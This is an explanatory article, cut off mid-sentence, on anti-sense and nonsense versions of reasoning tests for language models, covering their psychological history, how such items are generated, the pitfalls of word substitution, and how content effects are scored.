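# Anti-sense and nonsense test sets: does language-model reasoning depend on what the words mean?

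## Why a question's words are changed while its logic is kept

An anti-sense or nonsense test set is a reworded version of a reasoning test for language models. Each question keeps its logical form, and therefore its correct answer, but its statements now contradict facts about the world or mean nothing. Researchers compare a model's accuracy on the original and reworded questions to learn whether it works from the given premises or from what it already associates with the words.

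A short deduction shows the idea. It has one rule and one fact.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion | General knowledge suggests that the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | If X chases Y, then Y runs from X. The dog chases the cat. | The cat runs from the dog. | true |
| Anti-sense | If X chases Y, then Y runs from X. The mouse chases the cat. | The cat runs from the mouse. | false |
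| Nonsense | If X daxes Y, then Y zups X. The wumpus daxes the blick. | The blick zups the wumpus. | neither |

The conclusion follows in every row, and for the same reason. Write C for the relation in the "if" part of the rule, R for the relation in the "then" part, and a and b for the two individuals:

- for all x and y, C(x, y) → R(y, x)
- C(a, b)
- therefore R(b, a)

Substituting a for x and b for y turns the rule into C(a, b) → R(b, a). The fact is C(a, b), so R(b, a) follows. Each step is the same whether C means chasing or daxing.

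The dog, the cat and the wumpus are entities, the things or people that a statement is about. "Chases" and "runs from" are relations, which hold between entities, as "is the mother of" holds between two people. The anti-sense row changes an entity, but changing a relation would also work. For example, under the rule "if X chases Y, then Y feeds X", a cat feeds the dog that chases it. The nonsense row replaces both entities and relations with nonce words, which are invented, pronounceable words with no established meaning.

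A question can be rewritten fairly only if it states everything its answer depends on, including the rule. If the question included only the fact that the dog chases the cat, anyone could still answer the commonsense version by supplying the rule themselves, but nobody could answer the nonsense version, because the missing rule was part of the meaning of the replaced words.

### Inferring an answer and recalling it

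If a model reads the commonsense version and correctly answers that the cat runs from the dog, we learn very little about how it reached the answer. It may have applied the rule to the fact, or it may have ignored both and relied on its training text, which contains many cats running from dogs. Even without such a specific fact, a loose association between words can be enough to sway the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) gives the example of a model whose answer drifts towards "keep smoking" because lung cancer has been mentioned.

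Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. In *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984) describe how the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave syllogisms to adults in Central Asia who could not read and had never been to school. In one problem, the premises were that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and wet, and the question was whether cotton could grow in England. Luria's subjects answered correctly after some trouble, but they knew about growing cotton and did not need the premises. They mostly failed later problems that lay outside their practical knowledge, so Hawkins and colleagues attribute the cotton answer to knowledge rather than inference.

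Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as opposed to the information in the prompt. In the commonsense version, the two agree. In the anti-sense version they conflict, so a model that follows the premises says yes and a model that falls back on what it knows about cats and mice says no. In the nonsense version parametric knowledge doesn't help, and a model must either infer or guess. The nonsense version therefore tests whether a model can manage without its knowledge rather than override it, and a model could be good at one of these and poor at the other.

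Parametric knowledge is not a defect, since most people who ask a chatbot about cats and mice want its knowledge of them and would be glad to have a false premise pointed out. Answering "no" to the anti-sense question is wrong only if the model should have taken the premises as given, so test designers tend to state that it should. The questions in CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems, include an instruction to imagine a "self-contained, hypothetical world" with only the listed conditions. Hawkins and colleagues told their four- and five-year-old subjects to pretend that everything in the stories was true.

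### Validity and truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not the premises are actually true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; so only the rich will enrol. An economist may think the first premise is false and still agree that the conclusion follows. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" if its premises are also true. All three versions of the chasing argument are valid, but only the commonsense one could plausibly be sound.

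Whether an argument is valid depends on each term keeping the same meaning from premises to conclusion, so a rewritten question must replace a word the same way everywhere it appears. If "cat" became "blick" in the premises and "florp" in the conclusion, the conclusion would no longer follow.

An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. Suppose that Y runs from X if X chases Y, and that the cat runs from the dog. It does not follow that the dog chases the cat, because the cat may be running for some other reason. But the conclusion is plausible, so a model that judges by plausibility will accept it. A test needs invalid arguments like this one as well as valid ones, since a model that always answered yes would otherwise score perfectly.

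*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that supposes puddles are bigger than seas and offers two conclusions: seas are bigger than puddles, or seas are smaller than puddles. Only the second follows from the supposition, even though the first is more believable. Because logic and belief can vary independently, an experimenter can keep a question's logic the same, change how believable its answer is, and attribute a difference in accuracy to the content. Lampinen and colleagues call such a difference a content effect.

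### In what respect the altered sets are out of distribution

Papers on these tests often describe the anti-sense and nonsense sets as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a model was trained or tuned. The term alone doesn't specify how they differ from that data. The chasing argument has the same logic and number of steps in all three rows, but the pairing of words with places in the structure is new, such as a mouse in the place of the chaser.

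Gui and Ji put this in the notation of causal diagrams, where an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

E → X ← S → Y

Here X is the prompt and Y the answer, including any reasoning written on the way to it. S is the logical structure of the question. E stands for the events that the question mentions, along with any other context that has no bearing on the logic. (An event, for Gui and Ji, is larger than an entity: "alarm" names an entity, "the alarm is set" an event.) Structure and events together produce the prompt, but only the structure produces the answer. In symbols,

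P(Y | S, E, X) = P(Y | S),

so once the structure is known, neither the events nor the wording of the prompt carries any more information about the right answer. If a question really does have this form, one can exchange E, hold S fixed and be sure that the correct answer stays put. An anti-sense or nonsense rewriting does just that.

In training text, events (E) and structures (S) do not vary independently. People write a great deal about smoking causing cancer and almost nothing about cancer causing smoking. Certain events therefore tend to appear with certain structures, and thus with certain answers, so a model can learn to predict the answer from the events. Gui and Ji call this correlation spurious because it fails when a test combines events and structures differently.

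"The data a model was trained on" can mean the vast body of general text it first learns from in pre-training, or the small set of examples of one task it learns from in fine-tuning. In Gui and Ji's experiments, the commonsense set counts as in-distribution for both, since its content resembles ordinary text and the fine-tuning examples are of the same kind. Anyone with the fine-tuning examples can check the claim about fine-tuning, but the claim about pre-training is closer to a reasonable presumption, because outsiders can seldom search the text behind a commercial model. It is fairly safe to presume that a random string such as "xvua", which Gui and Ji use in place of an event, is outside the pre-training distribution. The same presumption is less safe for an odd sentence built from common words, because people write fables, jokes and logic puzzles.

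### Dragons, catfish and bangas

Logic puzzles had absurd premises long before anyone used them in experiments. Lewis Carroll's *The Game of Logic* (1886) uses a board and coloured counters to teach the syllogism, an argument from two premises to a conclusion. One exercise starts from the premises that all dragons are uncanny and all Scotchmen are canny. Carroll doesn't vouch for either premise, explaining that a logician cares only whether the conclusion would be true if the premises were. Under his own rules the dragon premise is false, because he takes every statement that begins with "all" to assert that its subject exists. The conclusion that no dragon is a Scotchman still follows. To reach it, Carroll substitutes x for dragons, y for Scotchmen and m for canny, which turns an anti-sense problem into a symbolic one halfway through.

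Pfeifer and Schmid (2025), in *Störring and Lindworsky*, credit the first experiments on deduction to Gustav Störring. In Zürich in 1908, he showed four students premises made of bare letters and asked them to draw the conclusion and report how they had reached it. One of his arguments put T to the left of B and K to the left of T, from which it follows that K is also to the left of B. The letters have no meaning, but the conclusion depends on the meaning of "to the left of". If "daxes" replaces that phrase, the conclusion no longer follows unless we add a premise that daxing is transitive. In 1916 Johannes Lindworsky repeated the exercise with twelve participants and 130 problems about things like poplars and aspens. He used real content because he doubted that results from letters would hold for reasoning in general, a doubt that also applies to any nonsense test today.

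*The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time* (Parrott, 1967) describes how, in 1928, the psychologist Wilkins compared four tests of twenty syllogisms each, on familiar matters, letters, made-up terms ("all zygatropes are metathanes") and what she called suggestive material ("all metal is wet"). Ten years later Thurstone, in a study of mental abilities, had students judge arguments in which haystacks were catfish and catfish were typewriters. Wilkins found familiar material easier than suggestive material, but Parrott objected that she had relied on her own judgment of which premises her students would find suggestive. He also objected that her tests did not match exactly in logical structure, so part of the difference might have come from the logic. Parrott had students rate the truth of each premise beforehand, and he matched his tests for structure. His 99 undergraduates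 did best on syllogisms with false premises, less well on those with true premises, and worst when one premise was true and the other false. So even people do not always reason less accurately when the content is false. Later work on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, made materials of this sort routine.

A 1984 study by Hawkins and colleagues already used the full three-version design. They read 24 short syllogisms to 40 preschool children. Eight agreed with what the children knew, and eight contradicted it, as in this one: birds can fly, everything that can fly has wheels, so do birds have wheels? The other eight were about invented creatures called bangas, pogs and merds. On average, the children got 5.8 of the eight problems about invented creatures right, but only 1.0 of the eight contradictory ones. Guessing between yes and no would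 have given about four, so the children were answering the contradictory problems from what they knew about the real world.

The experimenters also asked each child "How do you know that?" and sorted the replies by whether they appealed to the premises or to the world. Children who heard the fantasy problems first appealed to the premises an average of 7.6 times during the session, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times in the groups that heard the problems in other orders. All the groups heard the same problems, so the difference must come from how the children understood the task.

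*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) was a forerunner of this work on language models. It concerned Winograd problems, which ask which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. In "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", the helper is Maria. If the names are switched, the helper is Anna. A system that relies on the name itself gives the same answer both times, so one of its answers is wrong. A fuller design appeared in July 2022 in the preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, the early version of the study by Lampinen and colleagues. They took their designs from the psychological literature but wrote new items, so that the problems could not have been in a model's training data. PrOntoQA, a set of deductions about real and invented categories, followed later in 2022, and CLadder in 2023.

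### One vocabulary for the versions

Because these researchers came from different fields, each group named the versions for itself.

| Source | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins, as described by Parrott | familiar | suggestive | symbolic; unfamiliar |
| Hawkins and colleagues | congruent | incongruent | fantasy |
| Lampinen and colleagues | belief-consistent | belief-violating | nonsense |
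| *In-Context Semantic Reasoners* | Semantics | Counter-Commonsense | Symbols |
| Gui and Ji | commonsense | anti-sense | non-sense |

The fourth row refers to *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang and colleagues, 2023). "Anti-commonsensical" is another name for anti-sense.

The columns match only roughly. Tang and colleagues use "semantics" to mean that words keep their ordinary meanings, which is not quite the same as sentences agreeing with the facts. Some of their problems contain sentences like "The squirrel needs the dog", which common knowledge neither supports nor rules out. Their Counter-Commonsense version changes a problem's rules but keeps its vocabulary. The fantasy problems of Hawkins and colleagues are only half nonsense, because "banga" is a made-up word but the premise that purple animals sneeze at people is in plain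 English and false. In the syllogisms of Lampinen and colleagues, "belief-violating" describes the conclusion, whereas Wilkins's "suggestive" describes the premises. An argument can have false premises and a believable conclusion, so two anti-sense tests may test a model in rather different ways.

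## How anti-sense and nonsense versions are made

Some designers write an abstract structure first and generate every version of a question from it, so they can compute the correct answer. Others replace words in an existing text and must then check that the original answer still holds.

### From a structure to a question

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA by generating the logical structure of each example before its wording. Their program first generates a hierarchy of three to ten categories, some of which have a property. It then puts an individual in one category and moves up the hierarchy, drawing one conclusion at each step, until the proof has the required length. Finally, it turns the hierarchy into English sentences and the last conclusion into a true-or-false question. Half the time, at random, it asks about the negation of the conclusion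 instead, so that "true" is not always the right answer.

A short item of this kind has four slots, A, B, P and m:

- every A is P
- every B is an A
- m is a B
- therefore m is P

*How to think step-by-step* (2024) gives two examples. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, so Max is bright. In the other, carnivores are spicy, vertebrates are carnivores and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy. The two differ only in the words that fill the slots. As printed, each example mentions only one property, so a model could answer "true" just because the question repeats that property. Saparov and He add distractor sentences, which play no part in the proof, to make such guesses unreliable.

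When the logic is more complicated, a designer may need a solver to find the answer. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, generate formulas of first-order logic (the logic of "every", "some", "and", "not" and so on) with at most two variables. With this limit, a program can always decide whether a conclusion follows. They pick three to five premises that can all be true together and use the theorem prover Z3 to search for a conclusion that follows. They then add five conclusions that do not follow, built from the same names and predicates as the valid one.

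*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, as when we learn that a bird is a penguin and stop expecting it to fly. A program draws a graph of categories and properties, puts a name in each slot, and turns each link into a sentence with a template such as "[subject] is a kind of [object]". The model first receives background premises and then one new fact at a time. After each addition, a program called a resolver computes from the graph whether the answer is yes, no or unknown, with specific information overriding general information. The resolver uses only the links, so changing the names cannot change its answer.

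NeuLR, by contrast, is built from older reasoning datasets. In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced the names, species and properties in existing items to make 3,000 new ones that depend on the old answers.

### One family rule under seven substitutions

Tang and colleagues use this rule about families, where ∧ means "and":

sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)

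The table shows it applied to Queen Elizabeth II, her sister Margaret and her son Charles, followed by seven rewrites of the item. The conclusion follows logically in every row.

| Operation | Rule | Facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If x is the sister of y and y is the mother of z, then x is the aunt of z. | Margaret is the sister of Elizabeth. Elizabeth is the mother of Charles. | Margaret is the aunt of Charles. |
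| Swap entity names | Unchanged | Charles is the sister of Margaret. Margaret is the mother of Elizabeth. | Charles is the aunt of Elizabeth. |
| Permute relation names | If x is the aunt of y and y is the sister of z, then x is the mother of z. | Margaret is the aunt of Elizabeth. Elizabeth is the sister of Charles. | Margaret is the mother of Charles. |
| Replace one element with an unrelated one | If x is the sister of y and y is the mother of z, then x is the dentist of z. | Unchanged | Margaret is the dentist of Charles. |
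| Use nonce words | If x is the drenner of y and y is the moxel of z, then x is the pliff of z. | Tavune is the drenner of Zorrib. Zorrib is the moxel of Kelmo. | Tavune is the pliff of Kelmo. |
| Use random strings | If x is the lnqgv of y and y is the wtrpa of z, then x is the oxjdk of z. | hq3Zt is the lnqgv of B8vnK. B8vnK is the wtrpa of m2Xcy. | hq3Zt is the oxjdk of m2Xcy. |
| Use bare symbols | r1(x, y) ∧ r2(y, z) → r3(x, z) | r1(e1, e2). r2(e2, e3). | r3(e1, e3) |
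| Use fictitious names | Unchanged | Orsla Venmark is the sister of Ilda Venmark. Ilda Venmark is the mother of Joren Venmark. | Orsla Venmark is the aunt of Joren Venmark. |

Swapping entity names creates a conflict only if the model has learned facts about the entities. Tang and colleagues illustrate their rule with Lisa, Alice and Bob, who are no one in particular, so swapping their names contradicts nothing the model has learned. The swapped row uses the royal family instead, so every fact in it is false. But the relation words keep their meanings, so a model that has learned what "aunt" means does not need the rule. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules from family problems written in ordinary words, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed (90.0% with the rules, 90.4% without).

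A swap can also be mild or drastic. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) studied models that identify which relation a sentence expresses. In "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", Leonardo was replaced with Michelangelo (another painter), Barack Obama (another person) or Stratolaunch (an aerospace company). Each sentence still expresses the relation of creating something, so the correct label stays the same. When both entities in a sentence were replaced, the models' average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, fell from 68.0 to 48.1 for entities with the same role, 39.2 for others of the same type and 16.0 for entities of a different type. These models were tuned for one narrow task, but the differences suggest that two anti-sense sets made by "swapping names" may not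 be equally hard.

Permuting the relation names keeps the vocabulary familiar but makes the rules wrong. Tang and colleagues changed "mother" to "sister", "parent" to "brother" and "female" to "male", among other things, which produced a rule that every male brother is a sister. In the table, "sister" becomes "aunt", "mother" becomes "sister" and "aunt" becomes "mother". By the new rule, Margaret is the mother of Charles. A model that uses the facts but ignores the rule could answer the original question from its knowledge of family words. Here it will wrongly reject the conclusion, because in ordinary English your sister's aunt is normally your aunt too.

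Replacing a single element leaves most of that knowledge usable. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) describes CLadder's anti-sense questions as replacing one randomly chosen variable with an unrelated concept, which produces claims such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". It matters which element is replaced. The table replaces "aunt", so nobody has reason to believe the conclusion. If "landlord" had replaced "mother" instead, the rule would have been just as odd, but the conclusion would still have been that Margaret is the aunt of Charles, which is true and which a model could answer correctly from memory.

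Replacing ordinary words with nonce words removes their meanings but leaves the grammar, which carries some meaning of its own. A reader can still tell that being a drenner is a relation between two individuals. *CxMP* (2026) cites a sentence from an older experiment with people, "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax", which readers take to mean that the blickit ended up with the dax. Language models seem to infer less from such sentences than people do, since their scores in *CxMP* dropped markedly with nonce words. The drop was smaller for constructions that contain informative function words.

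Random strings are more extreme replacements because they do not even resemble words. In NeuLR, each replacement is a prefix followed by six random characters. The prefix is NP for a name, SP for a species and ADP for a property, and the prompt explains these prefixes. In one item, the premises are that NPpEQFEK is a SPU4g85d and that SPU4g85d are afraid of SPArMPn0. The question is what NPpEQFEK is afraid of, and the answer is SPArMPn0. The relations "is a" and "is afraid of" stay in English, so a model can still use its knowledge of fear, though not of particular animals such as sheep and wolves.

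Tang and colleagues tried random letters as names for relations and found that ChatGPT often treated them as misspellings. It read "ntoea" as "not outgoing" and "atis" as "artist", and then reasoned about shy people and artists.

For their main experiments, Tang and colleagues therefore used bare symbols such as r1 and r2, which do not look like damaged words. One rule reads r3(A, B) ∧ r3(B, C) ∧ r2(A) → r8(A, C). If r3 is "parent" and r2 is "female", r8 must be "grandmother". The symbols alone do not reveal this, but they kept the people's first names, and r2 is true of Elena and Luisa, while r1 is true of Philipp and Patrick. A model could work out from the names which symbol means "female", then reconstruct some of the family vocabulary. ChatGPT seems not to have benefited from the names, since its accuracy on one family tree was 54.5% with them and 57.5% with labels such as e1 and e2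 instead.

Replacing real names with fictitious but plausible ones removes the least meaning. A model has learned nothing about Orsla Venmark in training, but it can still recognize the name as a person's and use what it has learned about sisters and aunts. Nothing in the item is false or meaningless, so this version falls between the commonsense and nonsense sets. It suits long documents, for which *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that keep totals, plurals and the order of dates consistent.

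### Generating nonce words

A nonce word has to look like a word without being one. Sadhu and colleagues generate theirs a character at a time with a Markov model, which is in effect a table of probabilities:

P(next character | the n − 1 characters before it)

The program estimates these probabilities from lists that include real nouns and adjectives. After "str", for example, a vowel is likely and a "q" is not. The program treats the beginning, middle and end of a word separately, because many English words end in "ng" but none begins with it. A technique called Kneser–Ney smoothing reserves a little probability for continuations that never occur in the lists, so the program treats them as unlikely rather than impossible. The program can also fix the ending of a word to make it look like a noun or an adjective. It checks that the letter sequences are legal, then filters out real English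 words, repeated characters and unpronounceable runs of consonants.

The results include "Kitylu", "Atool" and "Deraw", which Sadhu and colleagues suggest as names for kinds of tool. "Atool" is a poor choice because it contains the word "tool". *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes a stricter filter. Its nonce words came from Wuggy, a generator that preserves the syllable structure and letter-transition frequencies of real words. The experimenters then excluded any candidate that shared a stem with a dictionary word, sounded like one, or could be turned into one by inserting, deleting or replacing a single letter. "Atool" would fail this test, as would "Deraw", which is one letter away from "draw".

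Invented words may suggest some meaning even after strict filtering. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that the letter patterns of invented words guide how people process them, but that language models show little sensitivity to these patterns. A word that sounds sharp or heavy to its designer may therefore suggest less to the model.

A bigger leak in DERELAB is that only the entities have invented names, while the broad categories and the properties are real. In the sample sentences, a Zibber is a tool, and tools are generally made of titanium. A model that has learned what tools are usually made of can use that knowledge as well as the premises, although Sadhu and colleagues argue that correct answers can only come from the premises because the entities mean nothing to any model.

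Rabern and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary instead of a generator. They have two parallel lexicons, one English and one in the style of Lewis Carroll, with three names and thirteen predicates in each. "A human chased a donkey that chased it" corresponds to "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it", and both express the same formula:

∃x∃y((Nx ∧ My) ∧ (Rxy ∧ Ryx))

In the formula, there is an N and an M, and each stands in relation R to the other. The Z3 solver works on the formula, so its result applies to both the English and the nonsense version. Ten models averaged 83.0% accuracy at judging what logically follows in English and 84.4% in Lewis Carroll's nonsense words.

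This near-equality is less informative than it looks, because the test compares neutral content with somewhat unfamiliar content and includes no believable content. Borogoves, toves and raths come from "Jabberwocky", one of the best-known poems in English, which a model trained on general text has almost certainly met. Some of the verbs are barely nonsense, as "chortled" has long been an ordinary word. The English sentences are neutral ones like "Every monkey kicked a human", which common knowledge neither supports nor rules out.

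### What makes a substitution fair

A consistent renaming keeps valid arguments valid if it leaves logical words such as "every" and "not" unchanged. To keep invalid arguments invalid, the renaming must also be one-to-one, never giving two names the same replacement. For example, "Ann is the mother of Carl" does not follow from "Ann is the mother of Bob", but if the renaming changes both Bob and Carl to Dan, the premise and conclusion become the same sentence and the argument becomes valid.

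Replacing a name is easy to get wrong when the new name already appears in the question. Tang and colleagues describe a small family in which Alice is Bob's mother, Amy is Alice's sister and Momo is Lily's sister, so Amy is Bob's aunt. Suppose a designer wants to replace Alice with Lily.

- If the designer changes only the first fact, Lily is Bob's mother, and his aunt is now Momo.
- If Lily replaces Alice everywhere, Amy and Momo are both Lily's sisters, and Bob has two aunts.
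- If Alice and Lily trade places everywhere, Amy is Lily's sister, Momo is Alice's sister, and Bob's aunt is still Amy.

All three texts read equally well. If the answer key still lists "Amy", a correct answer is marked wrong after the first change, and so is the correct answer "Momo" after the second.

The replacement should also be of the same grammatical type as the original word. When Tang and colleagues converted a set of problems about animals, "The cow is round" became "The e14 is e2" and "The cow likes the bear" became "The e14 likes the e4". Here e2 stands for an adjective and e4 for a noun, but the symbols don't show the difference. A reader could take "The e14 is e2" to mean that e14 and e2 are the same thing, and so draw quite different conclusions. NeuLR's prefixes are clumsy, but they prevent this misreading.

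The premises must also state whatever the replaced words implied. "Margaret is the sister of Elizabeth" implies that Margaret is female, but r1(e1, e2) doesn't imply that e1 is. A sample problem in LogicSkills begins by stipulating that everything is a tove, a borogove or a rath, that nothing is more than one of these, and that there is at least one of each. If the problem used ordinary English words, few readers would need to be told, for example, that no donkey is a human.

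Finally, the versions should form matched pairs, with the same premises in the same order, the same distractors and the same format. Tang and colleagues did not always match the format. For each version, they used either English sentences or logical notation, whichever gave better results, which was usually English for ordinary words and notation for symbols. On one family tree, ChatGPT scored 69.3% with ordinary words in English and 52.6% with symbols in notation, a gap of 16.7 points. The gap is 8.8 points if both versions are in notation and 20.3 if both are in English. Some of the apparent effect of meaning may therefore come from the format.

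Designers still need to check the labels, and nonsense words make this harder for people as well. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) lists one CLadder question as defective. In it, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and there are no other factors or causal links. The probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. Does jyka make kwox more likely through yupt? CLadder's answer is no, which is right unless rounding has hidden a small difference. Jyka can affect kwox only through yupt, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is 3% − 3% = 0. The paper's objection is that the question gives no probabilities for yupt, but the calculation doesn't need them.

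## How the scores are compared and what they can show

A model that works only from the premises should score about the same on all three versions of a test, while one that relies only on world knowledge should score very differently on each. Most models probably do some of both, so it helps to know what scores a mixture would produce.

### A mixture of inference and belief

Let r be the share of questions that a model answers by correct inference. On the rest it follows belief, saying yes if the conclusion fits what it has learned about the world and no if it doesn't. Suppose that every question is yes-or-no, and that belief always agrees with the right answer in the commonsense set and always opposes it in the anti-sense set. In the nonsense set there is nothing to believe, so the model guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is then:

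- commonsense: r + (1 − r) = 1
- anti-sense: r
- nonsense: r + (1 − r)/2

| Share of answers inferred | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| r = 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| r = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

This mixture is a hypothetical example. It also assumes that r is the same in all three sets, which wasn't true of the preschoolers in the 1984 study by Hawkins and colleagues. Their scores correspond to an r of about 0.13 on the contradictory problems but 0.45 on the problems about invented creatures. The children apparently inferred much more often when the premises didn't conflict with anything they knew.

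Adults might do the opposite. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory called selective scrutiny, in which people uncritically accept arguments with believable conclusions and reason carefully only about those with unbelievable ones.

Psychologists use similar algebra in a method called process dissociation, which Larry Jacoby developed to separate conscious from automatic influences on memory. It compares items on which two processes favour the same answer with items on which they favour different ones. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* estimates the deliberate process, which here would be inference, by subtracting the error rate on conflicting items from the accuracy on agreeing items. In the middle row of the table, that gives 100% − 30% = 70%, which is r. The formula also works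 if the commonsense score is below 100%, but it assumes that the two processes are independent. Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that this assumption has been controversial.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) offers a conjecture, without evidence, about why a model would fall back on belief rather than guess. Most valid arguments in ordinary text may also have true premises, so a model would see few valid arguments with false premises and might come to associate validity with plausibility.

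### Contradicting a belief and merely sounding odd

The anti-sense score in the mixture is low because belief favours the wrong answer, but in many anti-sense items it doesn't. "The cat runs from the mouse" contradicts what a model has learned about cats, while "Margaret is the dentist of Charles" is only unexpected. A model that fails to infer the second conclusion has little reason to answer no rather than yes, so it is in nearly the same position as with nonce words.

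If a proportion k of the anti-sense items contradict a belief and the others are merely odd, the mixture gives

accuracy = r + (1 − r)(1 − k)/2

If a model infers 70% of its answers (r = 0.7), its accuracy is 70% when all the items contradict a belief, 77.5% when half do, and 85% when none do. So a score of 85% could come from a model that infers 70% of its answers on merely odd items, or from one that infers 85% on contradictory items. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of how believable the items are, such as the ratings Parrott collected from his students.

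Rewording can also raise accuracy if the original wording was misleading. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe Kai, a community leader who is passionate about his Pacific Islander heritage, and ask whether it is more probable that he works in law enforcement or that he works in law enforcement and also takes part in cultural preservation groups. The second option can't be more probable, because it includes the first, but it is tempting because the extra detail suits Kai so well. They replaced that detail with an irrelevant one, that he learns to play the ukulele, and predicted that a model swayed by associations would do better on the new version. They set the direction of the predicted change beforehand and did not count a change in the other direction as support for their hypothesis.

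### Gaps, ratios and the content effect

Suppose a model scores 95% on the commonsense set, 80% on the anti-sense set and 88% on the nonsense set. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this part unless a source is named.) Its accuracy gap is 15 points on the anti-sense set and 7 on the nonsense set. On the anti-sense set, its error rate rises from 5% to 20%, so the ratio of error rates is 4. A weaker model that falls from 65% to 50% has the same 15-point gap, but its ratio is only 50/35, or about 1.4. The ratio is more informative when accuracy is high, since a fall from 99% to 97% is a gap of only 2 points but triples the errors. It is also less stable there because it depends on few mistakes.

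The spread across the three sets is the highest score minus the lowest, which is again 15 points for the first model. It doesn't depend on which set has the highest score, so a model that did best on the anti-sense set could have the same spread.

These measures compare whole sets. To find a content effect in judgments of validity, researchers usually divide the arguments into four groups: valid and believable (VB), valid and unbelievable (VU), invalid and believable (IB), and invalid and unbelievable (IU). *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* measures the effect as the advantage when content supports the logic. For these four groups, that can be written as

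(VB + IU)/2 − (VU + IB)/2

where each abbreviation stands for the accuracy in that group. The result is positive if belief pulls answers its way and negative if it pushes them the other way.

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, used an unsigned version for its 2026 task on syllogisms. It averages the accuracy differences between believable and unbelievable arguments, and between valid and invalid ones:

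CE = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)/4

The organisers' website describes the ranking as a plain ratio of accuracy to content effect, which would mean dividing by zero for a system with no content effect. The participants' papers give a formula that avoids this problem, where ln is the natural logarithm:

combined score = Accuracy/(1 + ln(1 + CE))

The three systems below all have 95% accuracy.

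| System | VB | VU | IB | IU | Signed effect | CE | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Accepts some believable but invalid arguments | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Too ready to answer "invalid" | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 34 |

The last system's answers don't depend on believability, yet it loses almost two thirds of its score because CE also counts a preference for one answer over the other. This happened to a real system, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), in which a language model extracted the logical structure of each syllogism and the pipeline passed it to the solver Z3. Used alone, this pipeline got 50.5% of the believable valid arguments right and 53.9% of the unbelievable valid ones, compared with 98.0% and 97.2% for the invalid arguments. Its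 signed effect was about −2 points, but its CE was 26.28.

The errors came from the language model, not the solver. The model sometimes misread a sentence, for example turning "there are no humans that are not made of glass" into a claim that no humans are made of glass. Such a misreading usually makes a valid argument invalid, but it seldom does the reverse.

The combined score is also very sensitive to small content effects. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what would happen to a system with no bias at all, whose true accuracy a is the same in every group. With N questions in each group, its expected CE is about

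200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

An unbiased system's expected content effect (CE) isn't zero, because its accuracy on the four groups will differ a little by chance, and taking absolute values stops the differences from cancelling out. The competition's main English test had 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each group, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have an expected CE of about 2.3. That alone lowers its combined score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues simulated many such systems and found that only four of the competition entries had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased system's.

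The problem remains on a much larger test. If an otherwise perfect system gets one of 1,000 questions wrong, with 250 questions in each group, its accuracy is 99.9% and its CE is 0.2, but its combined score falls from 100 to about 84.5.

### Ability and willingness to say yes

A difference in accuracy can also come from a change in how readily someone accepts arguments in general. Trippas and colleagues reprint the results of a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which people judged syllogisms with terms such as "cigarettes" and "addictive things". When the conclusions were believable, people accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Many psychologists took results like these to mean that people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the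 conclusion is unbelievable.

Signal detection theory offers another explanation. Suppose that each argument seems more or less strong to a person, that valid ones seem stronger on average, and that the person accepts any argument above some threshold. A believable conclusion may simply lower the threshold. For instance, someone with a fixed ability might accept 69% of valid and 31% of invalid arguments at a strict threshold, a difference of 38 points. At a lenient threshold, the same person would accept 93% and 69%, a difference of only 24 points. The standard measure of ability in this theory is

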